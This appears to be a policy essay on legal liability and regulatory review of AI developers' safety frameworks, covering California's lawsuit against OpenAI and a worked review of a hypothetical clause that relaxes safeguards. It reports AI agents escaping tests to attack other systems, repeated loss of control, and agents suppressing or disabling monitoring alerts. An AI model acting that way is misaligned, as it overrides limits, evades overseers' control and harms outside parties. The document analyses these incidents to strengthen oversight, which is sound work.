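California lets claimants use a defendant's own safety rules as evidence. In *Dillenbeck v City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car answering an emergency call, the state's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's safety rules. It reasoned that an employer who adopts a safety rule has made an informed judgement that the precaution is feasible and will not interfere with the work.

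The Indiana Supreme Court was more cautious in *Wal-Mart Stores v Wright* (2002). Wright had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's manual was evidence of what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may ask more of its staff than the law does, and it wanted to encourage this without turning every company's best practice into a legal duty.

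New York's highest court gives companies still more protection, because it does not treat a company's own rule as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. The Metropolitan Opera's policy was for ushers with flashlights to guide people to their seats, but in 2005 the court rejected a claim against the opera by a woman who was hurt when another audience member fell on her in the dark.

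The Californian approach can discourage strict rules. Suppose two developers' agents escape from tests and damage other companies' systems, and each developer takes an hour to shut its test down. One developer has a rule requiring staff to do this within ten minutes, while the other only requires them to act "promptly". A jury could treat the first developer's rule as evidence that ten minutes was feasible, so the second developer would look better in court because it had asked less of its staff.

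This effect is probably limited. A claimant suing the second developer could call an expert witness, or use the first developer's rule as evidence of what the industry can do. Strict rules also prevent accidents, and the resulting lawsuits, if staff follow them. But lawyers reviewing a draft framework will usually consider whether a sentence might lose a case before they consider whether it might prevent an accident.

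When a company makes improvements after an accident, a claimant generally cannot use them in court to prove earlier negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger. A legislature could give strict safety frameworks similar protection by adopting New York's rule for them. Some victims would then lose good evidence that the developer knew how to prevent the harm.

### California's suit against OpenAI

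Bonta's office began investigating the July attack on Hugging Face and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

The suit makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models closely and to test them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the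 attack that agents had escaped.

The allegation about internal policies matters for a different reason here than in a negligence case. If OpenAI told the public that it had strict controls, a broken policy is evidence that the statement was misleading, even if the policy demanded more than reasonable care. New York's protection for companies whose manuals exceed that standard would not help a company accused of misrepresenting how well it followed its manual.

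Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reported, but Bonta points to an alleged intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

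They also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times.

Neither claim is based on SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The state could argue in its unfair competition claim that a breach of SB 53 was an "unlawful" practice, but the Los Angeles Times and IBTimes UK accounts of the suit mention no such argument. SB 53 may also have been little use against this incident, because the state said that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

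The state wants injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the OpenAI bodies named in the suit, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum under SB 53 for a single violation. However, courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, which can make the total far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

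OpenAI has publicly replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company added that it had worked extensively and transparently since the attack to understand and address misaligned activity by its models, meaning behaviour contrary to the company's intentions.

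If OpenAI used the first point as a defence, that defence would resemble the tug owner's. Showing that nobody yet knows a safer way to test such models might help OpenAI, because a judge deciding the nuisance claim has to weigh the value of the testing against the danger. It would help much less to show only that its competitors had been equally careless.

Bonta has also used OpenAI's own research reports against it. The state's case cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A state can hardly ignore such an admission, but other developers may now publish less about their failures. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem.

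The filing is the latest known step in the case. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### How soon a court can act

Bonta sued four months after the attack, faster than most legislatures could have passed a law. A final judgment may take much longer. Hand's decision came more than four years after the barges sank. The lead paint case began in 2000, and the companies did not settle until 2019.

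A judge can order changes before a trial. California sued Uber and Lyft under the Unfair Competition Law in May 2020 for treating drivers as independent contractors, and in August a judge ordered them to stop. An appeals court upheld the order in October, but voters exempted the companies before it took effect. The case relied on a recent statute that defined who counts as an employee. No equally specific rule covers how to contain an AI agent, so a judge may be more reluctant to act before hearing all the evidence.

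The same lack of detail makes it hard for a developer to know whether its rules are good enough. It cannot ask a court to approve its framework in advance, and a jury that later judges the framework will know that an accident happened. Courts in different states may also reach different answers, as the paint and opioid cases suggest. This uncertainty could push a developer to take more care than any written rule would require, or just to buy more insurance and hire more lawyers.

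Courts can apply general law when a developer's safety rule is too weak as well as when the developer breaks it, but usually only after harm or deception. In the earlier example, a committee decided that a doubling of research speed was not "substantial". If the model later helped someone carry out an attack, the victims could argue that the company had set its threshold carelessly. They would have to prove that stronger safeguards would have prevented the attack. Before any attack, the same people would have no negligence claim, and a deception claim would fail if the company had described its threshold honestly. A nuisance claim would require the state to show that using the model already put the public at serious risk.

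A lawsuit may be useful even if the state never wins a judgment. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring. He also said that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Regulators could use that evidence to write more specific rules for every developer. If the case settles before trial, much of the evidence may stay private.

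## A worked review of one clause in a developer's safety framework

A regulator that reviews a framework before anyone is hurt has to go through it clause by clause. Some of the hardest clauses to judge let a developer relax its safeguards, or go ahead without them, because a competitor has released a similar model or soon will.

OpenAI announced its version in April 2025 in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's, but that would ensure little protection if the competitor had almost no safeguards.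 An internal safety group recommends what safeguards to require, but under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those leaders.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No replacement is known to have appeared by early December.

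Anthropic's duty to delay applies only in certain competitive situations, whereas OpenAI has a general duty with an exception for competitors' conduct. The latest known text is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July. The duty covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped double the overall pace of AI progress. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself.

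If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will also delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

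Neither duty applies if one competitor has a highly capable model with poor safeguards, which may be when the public most needs the other developers to be careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major part in its decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report.

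### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was much firmer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. A 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures alone.

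Its main reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the others can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The Centre for the Governance of AI describes another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Reaching a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions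 under that pressure. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic who pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. It also acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

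Gallagher, writing about the Midas Project's research, treats the change as evidence that companies will weaken their rules when competition makes them a disadvantage. She cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developers would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Yet she thinks Anthropic's old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is close to the company's own explanation. Gallagher and Anthropic both want rules that cover every developer, but they disagree about how much a company should promise before such rules exist.

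### An example to review

Suppose that clause 7 of a developer's framework reads as follows:

> If a competitor has released, or is close to releasing, a comparable model, the company may relax any safeguard in this framework, provided that this does not significantly increase overall risk.

The developer wants to use this clause to release a model without one of its safeguards. The clause and the risk figures that follow are invented for this example.

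Existing models from all companies create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 50 people. Releasing the new model without the safeguard adds a chance of 1 in 10,000, counting only events that would not have happened anyway. The safeguard would remove this added risk.

One release therefore raises the existing risk by a tenth, and the developer says this is not significant. Five such releases would raise it by half. If each developer compares its model with the risk at the time, the later releases look even less important than the first:

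First release: 1 in 10,000 added to 10 in 10,000, or 10 per cent

Fifth release: 1 in 10,000 added to 14 in 10,000, or about 7 per cent

The more often developers use the clause, the easier it becomes to use.

### Required topics

A reviewer applying California's list of subjects needs only the framework, and clause 7 would almost certainly pass. The clause describes how the developer approaches safeguards, including when it will drop them. The developer's best defence is that this description is what the law requires. The developer would have to avoid claiming elsewhere that the safeguards always apply, because that could be a misleading statement.

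The words "comparable", "close to" and "significantly" might fail New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail". But the developer could fix this by defining a significant increase as anything above 20 per cent. That would make the clause clearer but no safer, because each of the five releases would pass.

### State of the art

To apply this standard, the reviewer needs to know what other developers promise and whether better methods exist. The developer can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors into account, and that the Frontier Model Forum describes marginal risk as one of two approaches to setting thresholds, the other being a fixed historical baseline. A reviewer would therefore struggle to reject clause 7 just for mentioning competitors.

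The clause is still weaker than either company's version. It does not require the developer to announce the change, as OpenAI promises to do, or to get the board's approval, as Anthropic must when comparison with competitors plays a major part. A standard based on the state of the art could require both, and could also require the developer to stay more protective, as OpenAI promises.

Stelling and colleagues did something similar for whole frameworks. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the study and grouped the criteria under four headings. For each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion, the researchers published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They also calculated what a framework would score if it combined the best existing answer to each criterion.

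| Criteria | Median developer | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance had the largest gap between the median and the best answers. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having a dedicated executive risk officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent and the median was zero. Seven developers scored zero on internal audit. Most developers also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and their plans for preventing loss of control were mostly open research directions.

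Clause 7 also falls short of the scoring criteria. Under those criteria, a framework should state the most risk the company will accept and match each measured level of risk with a required strength of safeguards. If the company cannot achieve that strength, it should pause. Under clause 7, a model whose measured risk had not changed could need strong safeguards in March and weaker ones in April because a competitor had released something in between.

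These scores are good evidence that a commitment is feasible, since at least one company has already made it. They cannot show that a company keeps its commitments or that its thresholds are low enough to be safe. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement and the weights they gave the criteria. A developer could gain points by adding a commitment to its framework even if a clause like this one later let it ignore that commitment. Even the combined 54 per cent leaves the best current practice far short of what the researchers expected from other high-risk industries.

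Anthropic's score of 34 per cent, the highest overall, also predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it does not apply to the current version. Zhu's later study counted how developers had changed their commitments but did not score the frameworks again.

A reviewer would probably find that clause 7, as written, falls behind the state of the art. The developer could probably keep the clause by adding the conditions its competitors already accept.

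### Reasonable practicability

Under this standard, the developer has to supply evidence of what the safeguard costs and how many deaths it would prevent. Clause 7 is inadequate because it lets the developer drop a safeguard without showing that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and a competitor's release does not raise that cost.

The developer's best defence is that a competitor's unprotected model may make the safeguard less useful. If an attacker could get the same help from that model, blocking the request might only send the attacker there. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If two companies' models could each escape, containing one removes a separate source of danger, however careless the other company is.

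The developer might also win on the facts of this release even though the clause is inadequate. At £2 million per death, the yearly benefit of the safeguard is:

50 × 0.0001 × £2 million = £10,000

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £100,000 a year. If the safeguard costs £5 million, the developer can refuse it.

This result depends heavily on how many people the event would kill. If it would kill a million, the benefit is £200 million a year and the developer must spend up to £2 billion. A reviewer should therefore ask why the developer modelled an event with 50 deaths. Anthropic, for example, defines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons using events at least as bad as COVID-19.

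Developers' own decisions provide some evidence about costs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing power and that OpenAI now requires it when training its most capable models with reinforcement learning. The model that attacked Hugging Face had run without this monitoring because OpenAI underestimated the model. A competitor could still argue that its own models are less dangerous, but it could not easily claim that no developer can afford such monitoring.

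There is also some evidence that a developer can slow down alone. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delays costly. The six weeks would let Anthropic move technical staff to safety work and better protect model weights, though he said no specific danger had prompted the delay.

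Six weeks is much shorter than an indefinite pause while competitors continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants legislation to slow the whole industry instead.

His position suggests a stronger defence than cost. A delay that let a less careful company take the lead might increase the total risk, and a measure that increases risk is not a precaution. A reviewer should take this seriously but ask for evidence, such as which competitor would gain, how soon, and how much worse its safeguards are. Clause 7 does not require the developer to provide any of this.

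### A fixed risk limit

Now suppose the law sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk that any release may add. The new model adds ten times that much risk, so the developer could not release it without the safeguard. The same is true of each of the other four releases, even though each looked minor compared with existing models.

The fixed limit also gives the same answer however dangerous the existing models are. If they created a risk of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the new model would raise that risk by only 1 per cent. Under clause 7, this would seem to strengthen the case for releasing the model, although the expected number of extra deaths would be the same.

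The reviewer needs a defensible estimate of the added risk, and the developer's strongest counterargument is that nobody can produce one. The table shows what happens if the original estimate is ten times too high or too low.

| True risk added by each release | One release | Five releases | Limit of 1 in 100,000 | Most the developer must spend on the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Raises existing risk by 1% | Raise it by 5% | Just met | £10,000 a year |
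| 1 in 10,000 | Raises it by 10% | Raise it by 50% | Exceeded 10 times over | £100,000 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | Doubles it | Make it six times as high | Exceeded 100 times over | £1 million a year |

If all three estimates are plausible, the result depends on whether the developer must prove that its model is within the limit or the regulator must prove that it is over. Neither could prove its case, because the developer could not rule out the two higher estimates and the regulator could not rule out the lowest.

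Under the spending calculation, the developer can refuse a £5 million safeguard in all three rows, but the fixed limit forbids the release in two of them.

The level of the limit matters too. An AI release that added a risk of 1 in 10,000 would be within HSE's guideline of 1 in 5,000 a year for large industrial accidents, but a regulator would have to explain why a limit for one industrial site should apply to one AI model.

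A limit for each release does not control the total. If twelve developers each made four releases a year and every release only just met the limit of 1 in 100,000, together they would add:

48 × 0.00001 = 0.00048

That is almost half the existing risk, unless the companies withdrew older models at the same time. The law would also need a limit on the combined risk, and someone would have to decide how to divide that limit among competitors.

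Developers could also dispute what counts as a release. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Gallagher reports that Google at first relied on its evaluations of the older Gemini model, and later said it had done additional ones. She also reports that xAI set a maximum of 50 per cent on a test of how often a model lies, and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A numerical limit would need to specify which models and updates it covers, or developers would decide that themselves.

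### The reviewer's finding

Suppose that a regulator can reject a clause and that the law requires every safeguard that is reasonably practicable. The regulator can reject clause 7 without settling the probability of a disaster, because the developer has given itself permission to drop safeguards without doing the required comparison. Its finding might read:

> Clause 7 is inadequate. It lets the company relax a safeguard without showing that the cost of keeping it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. It does not define "comparable", "close to" or "significantly", and the company could use it repeatedly without adding up the effects. A competitor's unreleased model gives attackers no alternative, so it cannot justify relaxing a safeguard against them. The company must limit the clause to misuse that a competitor's released model already makes possible, and may not use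 it to relax safeguards against loss of control. Before each use, the company must give the regulator evidence that attackers could get equivalent help from the competitor's model. It must also compare the cost of the safeguard with the harm it would still prevent, and calculate the combined added risk from every use of the clause. The board must approve each use, and the company must publish its reasons before releasing the model. The company must submit a revised clause within 30 days, or clause 7 will lapse. Until the regulator approves a revision, the company must apply every safeguard in its framework as if clause 7 did not exist. If it has already released a model without a required safeguard under clause 7, it must restore the safeguard within 14 days or withdraw the model until it has.
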